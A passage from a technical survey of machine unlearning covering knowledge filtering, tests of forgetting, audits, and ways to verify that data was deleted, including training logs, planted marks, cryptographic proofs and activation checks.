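They also trained models of 50 million to 5 billion weights and found that filtering worked better on larger models, which fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subject while losing little other knowledge. They argue that this is because small models mainly learn the general patterns of language, which they can pick up from any text, while large ones also learn details found only in texts on the subject. Larger filtered models also seemed to resist fine-tuning better, but this is partly a result of how the test was designed. Roland and colleagues used the same amount of fine-tuning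 data for every model but increased the training data in proportion to model size, so the fine-tuning data was about a hundred times smaller relative to the training data for the largest model than for the smallest. They trained the two largest sizes only once each.

Filtering depends on finding the documents that should be removed. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data and treated the rest as harmless, the filtered models scored 0.85 on the removed subjects, so they had learned most of the material that filtering was meant to exclude. Filtering whole documents can also discard a lot of useful text to remove a few sentences, so *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* studies filtering individual tokens.

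The other drawback of filtering is the amount of training it requires. A company that discovers a problem after training has to train again, and if it wants one model with virology for a vetted laboratory and one without it for everybody else, it has to train both. Roland and colleagues' own method, GRAM, needs only one training run. It adds a small removable module to each layer for every sensitive subject. Text on virology always updates the virology modules, but updates the shared weights only half of the time in their 800-million-weight model. Switching the modules off removed the subject about as well as filtering did, and the removal was about as resistant to fine-tuning. With half the labels missing, GRAM scored 0.60, far better than filtering. A module specialised by labelled texts may also absorb most of what the model learns from similar texts without labels.

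GRAM only approximates a model trained on filtered data, because the shared weights still learn something from the sensitive text. It also has to be in place before training starts. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and may never do so. It adds that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method, including filtering, can separate them.

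*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that complete filtering makes a model independent of the removed examples but does not determine how quickly the model could learn them through later fine-tuning. Two models can give identical answers and still learn at different speeds. For example, a model whose output is a · b · x computes the same function with a = b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1, but a small gradient step changes the product a · b about 50 times as much in the second case.

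*DETER* (2026) describes language models of up to a billion weights, trained from scratch with medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. The researchers filtered out medical documents and also suppressed the learning of medicine during training. By their measure, the resulting models were more than twice as resistant to later fine-tuning, at every size, as models treated with filtering alone or with RMU.

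None of this stops a model from using information it receives while running. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when it was supplied in their input, for instance by a search tool.

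## Testing whether a method forgets

Researchers can test an unlearning method thoroughly on small models, because they can run it hundreds of times and retrain the model hundreds of times without the forget set. Even then, whether the method passes depends heavily on what they measure.

### Accuracy on the forget set

The most common test compares the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set with that of a retrained model. Triantafillou and colleagues report that in the 2023 competition on photographs of faces, retrained networks chose the right age group for 85.6% of the forgotten faces, and networks fine-tuned on the retain set did so for 93.6%. This gap correctly indicated poor unlearning. But several methods with similar gaps had very different results when the organisers compared the networks' answers image by image.

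Two models can have the same average accuracy even if they behave quite differently. Suppose a forget set contains 50 ordinary photographs and 50 odd ones, and retrained networks get all the ordinary ones right and all the odd ones wrong. An unlearned network that did the opposite would also score 50%, but its answers on individual photographs would easily distinguish it from a retrained one. Some methods also aim for the right average directly. SCRUB does this when it chooses among saved copies of the network, so a matching accuracy is hardly independent evidence that it worked.

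Another test measures how quickly a model relearns the forget set, compared with a model that was never trained on it. Such tests need care with language models, because Zico Kolter and co-authors found that some of the tests reteach the model the removed material. There is no standard test. *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of verification methods by Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), cites a case in which a model passed one criterion and failed another.

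### From attack rates to ε

Researchers can turn the success of a membership inference attack into a number on the same scale as a certificate. Here the true-positive rate is the share of unlearned models that the attacker labels "unlearned", and the false-positive rate is the share of retrained models that the attacker labels the same way. The limit that (ε, δ)-indistinguishability sets on any such test then becomes

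true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ

With δ = 0, this means

ε ≥ ln(true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

If an attack correctly flags 5% of unlearned models and wrongly flags 0.1% of retrained ones, the ratio is 50, so ε is at least ln 50, or about 3.9. The same attack is right only 52.45% of the time on average, which by itself is compatible with an ε of 0.1. Carlini and colleagues warned about this weakness of average accuracy.

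These rates are estimates, and small rates are hard to measure precisely. If the 0.1% came from one false alarm among 1,000 retrained models, the true rate could be as high as 0.47% at 95% confidence. Even if the 5% were exact, the bound on ε would fall to about 2.4.

The bound also depends on finding a good attack as much as on the method.

### One attack for each example

Until recently, most researchers tested unlearning with an attack that applied the same rule to every example. In a typical version, the attacker collects the unlearned model's losses on half of the forget set and on equally many test images, trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart, and tests it on the rest. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues call this a population attack and show that it can make unlearning look much more private than it is.

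Such a rule ignores how difficult each example is. Suppose networks that never saw a certain odd photograph typically give its label a probability of 5%, and after unlearning a network gives it 50%. That is ten times too high for this photograph, but a population attack would probably miss it because 50% is unremarkable among photographs in general. A probability that is too low can also reveal that a photograph was unlearned, for example if a network gives an ordinary photograph's label 60% after unlearning when networks that never saw it would give 99%.

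Hayes and colleagues adapt the per-example attack of Carlini and colleagues to compare networks that learned and then unlearned an example with networks that never saw it. The attacker converts each network's probability p for the example's correct label to log(p/(1 − p)), which makes the distribution of values roughly bell-shaped, and fits one bell curve to each group. The attacker then assigns a new network to the group whose curve makes its value more likely.

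To test this, they trained 256 ResNet-18 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and applied each unlearning method to 40 different forget sets per network. Each forget set had 200 images from one class. This gave 10,240 unlearned networks for each method. They used half to prepare the attack and half as targets. Before unlearning, both kinds of attack were right more than 78% of the time. After SCRUB, or after fine-tuning with a penalty that drives weights to zero, the population attack fell below 55%. The per-example attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times the population attack's, so if the population attack was right 54% of the time, the per-example attack was right 58 to 62% of the time.

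Both attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, so an attack that takes little compute may be good enough for choosing between methods. But it is a poor measure of how much protection the chosen method offers.

The averages also hid harm to some people. Every method left some forgotten images easier to identify than before. The risk also rose for many images in the retain set, and for nearly 70% of that set under one combination of gradient ascent and descent. Hayes and colleagues think this is to be expected, because many methods train further on the retain set and so may memorise it more thoroughly.

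Hayes and colleagues also fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 language model on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 special ones, which were random strings, invented private details and false answers. They then tried to remove one of these three groups. For the private details and the false answers, the per-example attack's accuracy never fell below 80%. For random strings, fine-tuning on the retain set worked best after two passes. By the tenth pass, the attack was as accurate as before unlearning, because the model gave the strings such low probability that they stood out.

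A model may no longer contain the strings it was meant to forget, yet still reveal that someone asked to remove them. Under the standard definition, retaining the strings and revealing the request both count as failures. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) proposes measuring them separately, as privacy and efficacy.

Stopping at the right moment for each example turned out to be difficult. Hayes and colleagues changed one method so that it stopped unlearning a string once the string's probability had fallen to the level that a model not trained on it would assign. The probabilities of many of these strings kept falling anyway, because unlearning the other strings affected them too, and the attack still succeeded more than 75% of the time.

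Even the per-example attack isn't the strongest possible one. It assumes that an example's values follow a bell curve, but Hayes and colleagues found an image whose values after unlearning did not. An unlearning method could look good simply because it produces values that don't fit the curve.

### The 2023 competition

Researchers had been testing their methods in so many different ways that nobody could compare the results directly, according to Google Research's *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge*. Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, hosted the challenge from September to November 2023 as part of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The 1,338 participants formed 1,121 teams and made 1,923 submissions.

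The teams had to remove the influence of about 2% of the training photographs from a ResNet-18 trained to predict people's age groups. This forget set contained all of the photographs of each person in it. Teams submitted code without seeing the photographs or the details of the attacks, so that they could not tailor their methods to the test. Unlearning had to take no more than about a fifth as long as retraining.

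*Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023) describes how entries were scored. The organisers ran each entry 512 times and compared the results with 512 retrained networks. For every forgotten photograph, they computed one number from each network's probability for the correct age group, then looked for the cut-offs that best separated the unlearned networks from the retrained ones. They used the error rates to estimate ε for that photograph. With 512 networks of each kind, the smallest error rate above zero is 1/512, so the highest finite estimate is ln 511, or about 6.2.

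A photograph earned one point if its ε was below 0.5, half a point if it was between 0.5 and 1, a quarter between 1 and 1.5, and so on. An ε of 3.9 was worth 1/128 of a point. The final score was

average points · (retain accuracy / that of retraining) · (test accuracy / that of retraining)

Because the points are averaged, the score does not guarantee anything for a particular person. A method would average half a point if it had an ε of 0.7 for every photograph, or if it protected half of the photographs almost perfectly and left the other half completely exposed. The organisers considered scoring by the worst photograph, but worried that this would be too pessimistic and would not distinguish between the entries.

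Most leading entries first damaged the network and then repaired it by training on the retain set. Some reset chosen weights or layers to random values, some added noise, and one trained the network to assign equal probability to every age for the faces to be forgotten. Triantafillou and colleagues later compared seven of the eight highest-ranked entries with published methods, including SCRUB and SalUn. Several entries scored higher than all the published methods, both on forgetting alone and after adjusting for accuracy.

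The entry that forgot best, by Sebastian Oleszko, reset 99% of the weights in most layers, keeping only the largest. Its score also fell the most when adjusted for accuracy. The result is plausible, because a method that keeps 1% of the weights is close to retraining.

The comparison favoured the entries somewhat, since their designers had spent weeks improving this score. The organisers tried to compensate by choosing the published methods' settings to maximise the same score. They also tried all the methods on a set of handwritten characters, using either the old settings or new ones found by a light search. Some entries still beat the published methods there, but the organisers found no settings that worked well for one of the leading entries. Some of the forgotten faces had nearly the highest measurable ε under all twelve methods tested.

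The amount of computation this kind of test needs is a serious obstacle. The unlearning runs for one entry could use as much computation as about 100 retrainings. For their most careful comparison, the organisers trained 20,480 networks on all the data and as many without the forget set, which gave them 20 fresh batches of 1,024 networks of each kind. Resampling from 8,192 of each gave a decent approximation. Versions of the test that needed less computation ranked the leading methods in the same order, except that the version used in the competition, which began every unlearning run from the same trained network, underrated one entry.

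A company that had to test every removal this way would be better off retraining. Testing a method once and then using it many times makes sense only if the results carry over to new forget sets and new data. The handwriting experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do.

### The July 2026 audit

The competition produced estimates of ε, which can be too high or too low by chance. The audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues produces a lower bound that holds with 95% confidence. It works as follows:

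1. Set aside a pool of examples that may be removed, and divide it into m batches.
2. Choose half of the batches at random. Train a model on them and the retain set, then unlearn them.
3. Guess from the finished model which batches were in the chosen half.
4. Repeat with new random choices and count the correct guesses.

If unlearning is perfect, every finished model looks as though it had been trained on the retain set alone, and the auditor can only guess blindly. If the method satisfies (ε, 0)-indistinguishability, no outcome is more than e^ε times as likely after one choice of batches as under the common reference model, and the same holds in reverse. Any two choices are therefore within a factor of e^(2ε) of each other. When there are N equally likely choices, this limits the auditor's chance of naming the right one:

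Pr[correct] ≤ e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + N − 1)

There are 20 ways to choose three batches from six. The auditor picks the right three 5% of the time at ε = 0 and at most 28% of the time at ε = 1. An auditor who was right 80% of the time would show that ε is at least 2.2, before allowing for chance.

With thousands of batches, nobody could guess the whole selection, so the audit counts how many batches the auditor guesses correctly and converts the average with a similar formula. The auditor may skip doubtful batches. Before guessing, the auditor runs training and unlearning dozens of times and fits bell curves to the results, much as Hayes and colleagues did. The auditor also knows the starting weights and the order of the training data, which strengthens the attack without invalidating the certificates under test.

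One test used a small image network trained on CIFAR-100, with a pool of 4,500 images chosen either at random or mostly from classes absent from the retain set. The other used a small language model that predicts Shakespeare's plays letter by letter, with the lines spoken by 33 characters as the pool. The table gives the lower bounds on ε for methods without a valid certificate in these tests. Where Sarmasarkar and colleagues tried several settings, it gives the range.

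| Method | CIFAR-100, random images | CIFAR-100, separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.2 |
| Alternating descent and ascent | 96–101 | 0–66 | 0.2–14.4 |
| Newton step with noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |

All of these methods failed by a wide margin on random CIFAR-100 images, but their accuracy would not have shown this. After fine-tuning, the network correctly classified 59% of the images it was supposed to forget and 53% of the test images, a gap small enough to look like fairly successful unlearning.

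An ε of 80 describes the whole forget set, where weak evidence from thousands of images adds up, so it does not mean that an attacker could identify nearly every forgotten image. By the audit's formula, the bound for gradient ascent corresponds to guessing correctly for about 66% of 3,000 images. When the auditor guessed only for the 200 clearest images, the bound fell to 29.6, but this corresponds to about 86% correct guesses, which is a more serious leak for the people in those images.

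Sarmasarkar and colleagues say the Newton step's certificate fails, with a bound of 142.5, because the network's loss is not convex. But Zhang and colleagues designed this method for non-convex losses, under other assumptions. In their audit, Sarmasarkar and colleagues also added a fixed noise of 0.001 per weight without stating what ε this should guarantee. The result is therefore strong evidence against the method at this noise setting, but weaker evidence against the proof. Ten times as much noise lowered the bound to 0.2, but also lowered test accuracy from 51% to 19%.

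### Why certified methods had small bounds

The audit also tested two certified methods for neural networks on CIFAR-100. The bound was about zero at every setting for Koloskova and colleagues' method, which clips the weights and adds noise, even where the certificate guaranteed only an ε of 100,000. The bounds were also small for Mu and Klabjan's rewind-to-delete method. Sarmasarkar and colleagues describe this as a sharp separation between methods with and without rigorous guarantees.

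Part of the gap between the heuristic methods and the clipping method comes from the audit's settings. For the heuristic methods on CIFAR-100, every image was its own batch, and perfect guessing could have produced a bound of about 1,000. The clipping method's audit used six batches of 750 images, and with 100 runs the formula gives a bound of only 3.2 even if the auditor never makes a mistake. (The paper's example of ten perfect runs, with a bound of 4.0, leaves out the final division by two.) Batch size also affected the results for gradient ascent, whose bound was as high as 90 with single images but at most 1.3 with batches of 500.

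A fairer comparison is possible for batches of 100, with 40 guesses per run. Gradient ascent had a bound of 13.3, while a version of the clipping method with far too little noise for a certificate had a bound of 0.007. This suggests that even this little noise hides the forgotten data from this attack.

The small bounds for rewind-to-delete are less informative because the network had learned little that it could forget. The method's certificate requires every training step to use all the data, and the network trained this way was only about 4% accurate on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

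Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested how sensitive their audit is on simple problems they could analyze mathematically. They clipped the weights of a linear regression and added enough noise to certify ε = 5. A simpler version of the audit, with 200,000 test samples, found a lower bound on ε of 1.5. For a certified Newton step on a model with one weight, the bound at ε = 5 was 0.3, and for logistic regression it was zero. The true ε may be lower than the certified value, so the audit's weakness may not account for all of these gaps. But a bound near zero is compatible with a much larger ε. The audit can refute a guarantee but cannot establish one, so the low bound for gradient ascent on Shakespeare does not prove that the model forgot the lines.

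The main theorem also assumes δ = 0, but the guarantees of the certified methods allow a small positive δ. Sarmasarkar and colleagues derive a version for positive δ, but with 4,500 batches and 3,000 guesses, even a δ of one in ten billion makes that version useless. Strictly speaking, the large bounds therefore rule out only guarantees with δ = 0.

Two of the three authors, Anastasia Koloskova and Sanmi Koyejo, helped devise the clipping method that did well. They have published their code, so others can repeat the audit with smaller batches or stronger attacks.

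Testing each heuristic method took 60 rounds of training and unlearning per setting, and each round took 45 minutes to an hour even for these small models. Guessing among the 20 ways to choose three of six batches took 1,000 rounds of preparation. Hayes and colleagues could test PaLM 2 only because they removed examples from a small fine-tuning set and could start every run from the same pre-trained model. A comparable test for pre-training data would require repeating the pre-training dozens of times.

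## Proving to an outsider that data was removed

A researcher testing an unlearning method can retrain the model as often as the budget allows, but someone who has asked a company to delete their photographs can't retrain it at all. They didn't see the training and don't have the other data, so they have to take the company's word that it did anything. A regulator may get more access but has the same reason to doubt the company, which saves money by doing nothing. Dixit, Hui and Saab point out in *The Measure of Deception* (2025) that retraining may also produce a noticeably different model, which gives a company another reason to avoid it.

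### The castle of borrowed blocks

The checker could ask to see the model's weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that the weights can't show whether the data was removed, because different training sets can lead to the same weights.

When someone asks for their data to be removed, an honest developer retrains the model without it, or retrains only one part of the model if each person's data went into a single part, as in SISA. But suppose the developer also holds an identical record from someone else that was not used in training. The developer could leave the model unchanged and claim that it was trained on that record instead. Inspecting the model would not expose the false claim, because the same model could have been trained without the first person's data. If the developer can also make records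 that have the same effect on training as others, the model never has to change, whoever asks for removal.

Different datasets can produce the same model. If a model estimates a mean, the data 2, 4 and 9 give 5, but so do 4 and 6, so an outsider who sees only the 5 can't tell whether the 9 was used.

In a neural network, each training step uses the average gradient of a batch of examples, and two different batches can have almost the same average. Thudi and colleagues prove that, for any error tolerance above zero, there are data sets with no example in common that can produce the same sequence of weights to within that tolerance. Training may therefore reach the same weights with or without a particular example. If "unlearned" means only that the weights could have come from training without the example, a model trained on the example can also count as having unlearned it, and a company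 can satisfy the definition by doing nothing. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can verify unlearning only by checking the procedure that the company ran. They compare unlearning to differential privacy, which is also a property of an algorithm and not of any single output.

### What the argument refutes

The argument rules out any definition based on a single set of weights, including Cao and Yang's standard for randomised training, which counts a result as complete if retraining could have produced it.

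Thudi and colleagues overstate their result when they write that it "invalidates all existing approximate approaches to unlearning", because it does not invalidate definitions that compare distributions. In the example of the cat photograph labelled "chair", an output of "cat" from a single network proves nothing about that network's history. But if a company always leaves the network unchanged, the network it returns will output "chair" 95% of the time, compared with 2% after retraining, so doing nothing clearly fails such a definition.

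Thudi and colleagues answer this by arguing that someone could choose the batches for retraining so that the whole distribution of models matches the original one. But the standard definitions compare unlearning with a fixed training algorithm, which draws its batches at random. Choosing batches to reproduce a forgotten example's effect also requires knowing that example, so its influence would return through the choice. Their answer does show that the company has to commit in advance to a training algorithm, including its random draws, and that somebody has to check that the company followed it.

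Certified methods need this check too. Their proofs hold only if the company took the prescribed steps and added the prescribed noise, and nobody can tell from one set of weights whether it did. Thudi and colleagues accept that these methods offer rigorous guarantees, but only when combined with evidence that the company ran the certified algorithm.

### Training logs

An outsider can check a training procedure by using a log of it. The company saves copies of the weights throughout training and records the batch and settings used at each step. The outsider then repeats some of the steps and compares the results. If the deleted example appears in none of the batches, the log seems to prove that the company trained without it.

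Researchers first designed such training logs to expose model thieves, who have only the finished model and can't easily invent a plausible history for it. In unlearning, the suspect is the company, which already has the genuine log and would have to falsify only the steps that used the deleted example. Thudi and colleagues compare the log to photographs of a castle under construction, which a thief would not have but the builder would, with only a few to retouch. A rule against changing the log would not help, because the company could submit a new one.

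How serious this is depends on how closely a false step has to match. Even an honest step rarely matches exactly when repeated. Computers round their results, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and graphics processors change the order of additions to save time. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured these differences in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, repeating a step gave weights about 10⁻⁸ away from the logged ones on the same type of processor, and about 10⁻⁷ away on another type. False steps made with known methods usually had errors several orders of magnitude larger than those of honest steps, though some came close. Training normally uses each example once in every pass through the data, and the false step for each pass would have to match, so a checker who repeats them all has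 a good chance of noticing the forgery.

The checker still has to decide how much error to allow. Suliman and colleagues describe a checker who sees errors of 10⁻⁸ on their own processor and sets the limit there. An honest company that trained on a different type of processor could see errors of 10⁻⁶ and fail. Baluta and colleagues would allow no error, since the same hardware, software and random seeds should reproduce every step exactly. They proved that the known methods of falsifying logs can't meet this standard. Suliman and colleagues also got zero error on identical processors with a setting that fixes the order of additions, but the checker may not have access to the original hardware.

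Dixit and colleagues give a theoretical reason why false steps are hard to find. They consider all possible data points whose gradient is within a tolerance τ of the deleted example's gradient. Under certain smoothness assumptions, the volume of this set is at most of order

τ^((d − r)/2)

Here d is the number of coordinates in an example, and r is a correction that equals 2 for linear regression. For an image of 784 pixels and a tolerance of 0.1, this gives 10⁻³⁹¹, leaving out constants. A random draw from ordinary data will therefore almost never produce a substitute. Dixit and colleagues infer that a dishonest company would have to use unusual data, which statistical tests could pick out. That doesn't quite follow, because the small volume shows only that substitutes are rare, and some of them could still look ordinary.

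To use a log, the checker needs every saved copy of the weights and every batch, and therefore access to everyone else's data. Thudi and colleagues expect checking training to be too expensive for ordinary users and suggest that a regulator could do it for them.

### Marks planted before training

Users can gather some evidence themselves if they prepare for it. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method called Athena, in which users put a private mark on part of their data before handing it over. The mark might be a few pixels set to fixed values, and the user gives all the marked images the same wrong label. A model trained on them learns to give that label to images with the mark. After asking for deletion, the user sends the model new marked images and counts how often it returns that label.

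Suppose the label comes back 80% of the time if the company kept the data and 10% of the time if it did not. The user sends 30 marked images and accuses the company if 10 or more return the label. The user would falsely accuse an honest company about once in 2,200 cases and almost never miss a dishonest one. If the label came back only 50% of the time when the company kept the data, the user would miss a dishonest company in about 2% of cases and would need to send more marked images to lower that rate.

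In experiments by Sommer and colleagues, 5% of users marked half of their data. With 30 queries to the model, the rates of false accusations and missed violations were both below 0.1%. The test still gave high-confidence results when the company used a defence designed to suppress such marks. The marks had little effect on the model's accuracy.

The user needs only ordinary access to the model, but must have planted the marks before training and must own enough data for the model to learn them. The queries must also go through an anonymous channel so that the company can't tell who is asking. A membership inference attack needs no marks, but a strong one takes data and computing power on a scale closer to the company's own.

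A mark's disappearance is also weak evidence that the unmarked photographs were removed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SMS* that retraining without both kinds of data removes both, but approximate unlearning may not, since it makes a model lose the marked examples much faster than the genuine ones. This fits the evidence from poisoned data, where shared marks were easier to remove than examples with nothing in common.

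Wang and colleagues instead embed a user's secret code in the genuine examples, with their correct labels. Besides its usual task, the model learns a second one that makes it encode the whole example, including the code. The user then trains a separate program to recognise the code in the model's outputs. This ties the evidence to the data the user wants removed, but the company has to train the model in this special way. Wang and colleagues assume that the company does so honestly and might cheat only when asked to unlearn.

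*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) and *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) found that a company can pass checks based on a model's outputs without removing the data.

### Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

If only the procedure can be audited, the company could prove mathematically that it followed it. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues built such a system in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022), using two cryptographic tools. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and finding two different inputs with the same hash is practically impossible. A succinct proof, or SNARK, lets someone show that a computation was done correctly without showing the checker all of its inputs.

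The company and its users first agree on the training and unlearning procedures, including the random seed. After every update, the company publishes hashes of the model, its training state, the list of training records and the list of deleted records. It then proves that

- the agreed procedure turned the old model into the new one,
- no record is on both lists, and
- no record has left the list of deleted records.

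Each person who asked for deletion also gets a short proof that their record is on the deleted list, so it can't be on the other list. The company has to provide a new proof at every later update, because otherwise it could put the record back. Either all users check every proof or they trust an auditor to do so.

The checker sees only hashes and proofs and has to trust little besides the cryptography, but the method takes an enormous amount of computation. The largest network that Eisenhofer and colleagues tested had one hidden layer of four neurons, or roughly 50 weights, and trained for three passes on 100 records with ten features each. Proving the training took 24 minutes and 16 seconds on a large server, and checking the proof took 6 minutes and 42 seconds. At the same rate per weight and example, proving 100 passes of a ResNet-18 through CIFAR-10 would take more than 170,000 years.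 Eisenhofer and colleagues did not try to optimise the proof system, so this figure is only a rough indication of how far the method was from practical use.

They also compared three ways of deleting ten of the 100 records from a linear regression.

| Procedure | Time to prove | Time to check | What the procedure guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s | Exact removal |
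| Amnesiac unlearning | 2 min 18 s | 49 s | None |
| Gradient ascent | 53 s | 20 s | None |

The proof shows that the company ran the agreed procedure, but not that the procedure removes the data's influence. Gradient ascent, for example, often leaves that influence in place even when the company can prove it ran the procedure correctly. The procedures that were quickest to prove here were also the ones with no guarantee of removal.

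*zkUnlearner* (2025) presents a later system of this kind, with specific defences against two known methods of falsifying training steps.

Secure hardware would avoid most of the extra computation. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't read or alter, and can sign a statement of which program ran. A regulator could approve an unlearning program and accept the signed statement as evidence. The regulator would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the strength of the seal, and would still learn only which procedure the company had run.

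### Looking inside the model before and after

Zhou and colleagues also propose a check that needs neither marks nor a record of the training. It compares what happens inside the original model and the supposedly unlearned one when both process the same images. For every image, it takes the activations of one or more layers and makes four measurements:

- how much the set of active units has changed,
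- how far the activations as a whole have moved,
- how many of the image's nearest neighbours among a set of reference images have changed, and
- how much less closely the image now fits in with reference images of its own class.

Any further training changes a network's activations to some extent, so the check needs a comparison. It makes the same measurements on an equal number of retained images and calculates, for each measurement j,

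G_j = average change on the forget set − average change on the retained images

The checker shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" many times and recalculates G_j each time to find out how large it could be by chance. The checker expresses each observed G_j in standard deviations from the average of the shuffled results, and accepts the company's claim if the second-largest of the four values is higher than chance would normally produce, so at least two measurements have to agree. The check was much less accurate without the retained images for comparison.

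Zhou and colleagues tested the check on ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of faces, using retraining, SISA and four approximate methods. It correctly accepted 98.9% of the models when the request was to remove a class or a person, and 94.9% when it was to remove a random tenth of the images. It rejected more than 99% of the models submitted by a simulated dishonest company that had left the activations unchanged. The check took about four seconds on a ResNet-18.

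These figures measure whether the check can tell that a company ran an unlearning method, not whether the data is gone. For class requests on CIFAR-10, it accepted 99% of the networks produced by SalUn, but in tests by Dehghani and colleagues, SalUn's networks recovered the forgotten class far better than a retrained network did. The check also often accepts incomplete removal. When a company removed only three quarters of the requested images before retraining, the check still accepted 84% of class requests and 65% of requests for individual images. A random tenth of the data is also far more than one person would normally ask to delete, and a smaller group provides less statistical evidence.

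The checker needs both models, the forget set, a sample of the retained data and a set of reference images. It doesn't need the weights, but it has to run the models in software that reveals their activations. It also has to trust that the software reports them correctly and that the company has handed over the real original model. This limits the check to regulators and auditors with considerable powers. Zhou and colleagues argue that a company trying to fake the internal changes would usually have to carry out the unlearning first to know what to imitate, so faking would save no work. They don't prove that faking is impossible, and they tested only image classifiers.

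### Copies, derived models and the model in service

No scheme yet shows that a company has kept no other copy of the data. Sommer and colleagues test only the model that users can query, and say that the test does not cover the company's other computers and storage. In the system of Eisenhofer and colleagues, a company could re-add a deleted photograph under another user's name, and the proofs would treat it as a new record. A public register of everything added might in principle reveal this, but an honest user could well have the same photograph or a very similar one.

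A company may have fine-tuned other models from the old one or trained them on its answers, and these can also carry the deleted data's influence. The cryptographic proofs follow the updates of a single model and the internal check compares a single pair of models, so neither covers the derived models. If the company published the old model's weights, people who downloaded them still have that version.

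There is also no agreed standard for what counts as sufficient evidence. Xue and colleagues warn that companies could report only the checks their models pass.

A model that passes every check may not be the one that customers use. Zhou and colleagues leave this problem out, as do Eisenhofer and colleagues, who point to separate research on proving which model produced a given answer. Such a proof would have to accompany every answer the service gives. Planted marks do test the live service, but only through its outputs.

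## Why proofs cover few of the methods in use

Most published methods of machine unlearning come without a guarantee, so the common view that theory lags behind practice is true of them. It is harder to judge whether this is also true of companies, because there is little public evidence that they use unlearning.

### Counting the methods

In their 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues sorted 132 papers on unlearning by the guarantee that each method offers.

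| Kind of method | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 9 | 7% |
| Certified, for convex losses | 14 | 11% |
| Certified, for non-convex losses | 11 | 8% |
| No guarantee | 98 | 74% |

Excluding exact methods and those for convex losses, only 11 of 109 papers offer a certificate. The survey favours methods that work on large models and includes convex ones only for completeness, so it probably undercounts theoretical work. Even with twice as many papers on convex losses, two thirds of the total would still have no guarantee. The 132 papers are also a small selection. When Wang and colleagues searched for "unlearning" in July 2024, they found 972 papers before removing duplicates.

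The certified methods for networks mostly use techniques from differential privacy. Of the papers without guarantees, 55 use fine-tuning and 17 use gradient ascent. No certified method in the survey uses gradient ascent, which is understandable because nothing in it moves the weights towards those of a retrained model. The statisticians Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, list unlearning among the problems in AI to which their field can contribute.

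Companies may not be using either kind of method on their commercial models, and may usually filter the models' answers instead. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, report that practitioners who want to avoid copyright violations currently lean towards prompting and moderation, which don't change the model's weights. They suggest that approximate unlearning may not be good enough for this purpose. Kurmanji helped design SCRUB, one of the better-known heuristic methods, so the suggestion comes partly from someone who has worked on such methods.

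### Guarantees for the worst case

A certificate has to hold for every data set and every forget set up to the permitted size, including ones that never occur in practice. Suppose a company publishes the average of 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1. Removing one number can move the average by as much as 0.001, which happens if that number is 1 and the others are 0. If the real numbers cluster around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a typical removal moves the average by only about 0.0001. The noise added to hide a removal has to cover the largest possible change, so it is about ten times larger than a typical removal needs.

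For neural networks the excess noise is far larger, because the proofs have to allow for training runs that drift apart at every step. The audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues gives some evidence that this much noise is unnecessary, because their attack found almost nothing even when a certified method used far less noise than its certificate required. But a stronger attack might have found more.

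Researchers can prove more if a guarantee doesn't have to hold in the worst case. Pandey and colleagues, for example, covered only most of the data sets that could have arisen. Such a guarantee may leave out people with unusual records, who most need protection because networks memorise unusual examples most strongly.

Certificates for deep networks probably need so much noise mainly because they must hold in the worst case. That requirement doesn't explain why so many papers lack even a weaker guarantee, such as one for typical data.

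### Repeated requests

Guarantees can also weaken as requests accumulate. Under the usual standard, the model after the 30th request has to resemble one retrained without any of the 30 people's data. Suppose a company uses differential privacy in training to limit the effect of one person's data to ε = 0.1, and then leaves the model unchanged when people request deletion. The limit for 30 people is 30 times as large, or ε = 3. The first person to ask gets a much stronger guarantee than the thirtieth, even if their requests are unrelated.

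In *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) consider this advantage artificial. They write that, under the usual standard, methods that fine-tune on the retain set need more noise or more computation as requests add up. Descent-to-Delete avoids this only by keeping its noiseless weights secret.

They propose instead to compare the actual model after the 30th request with the model the company would have if it had never held the 30th person's data and had handled the other 29 requests exactly as it did. Each person gets a certificate based on this comparison, and it remains valid after later requests.

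Their method answers each request with a fixed number of noisy gradient steps on the remaining data. For a strongly convex loss, these steps also shrink whatever noise is left from earlier requests. If they halve it, its variance falls to a quarter each time. With equal noise at every request, the total variance can then never exceed

1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3

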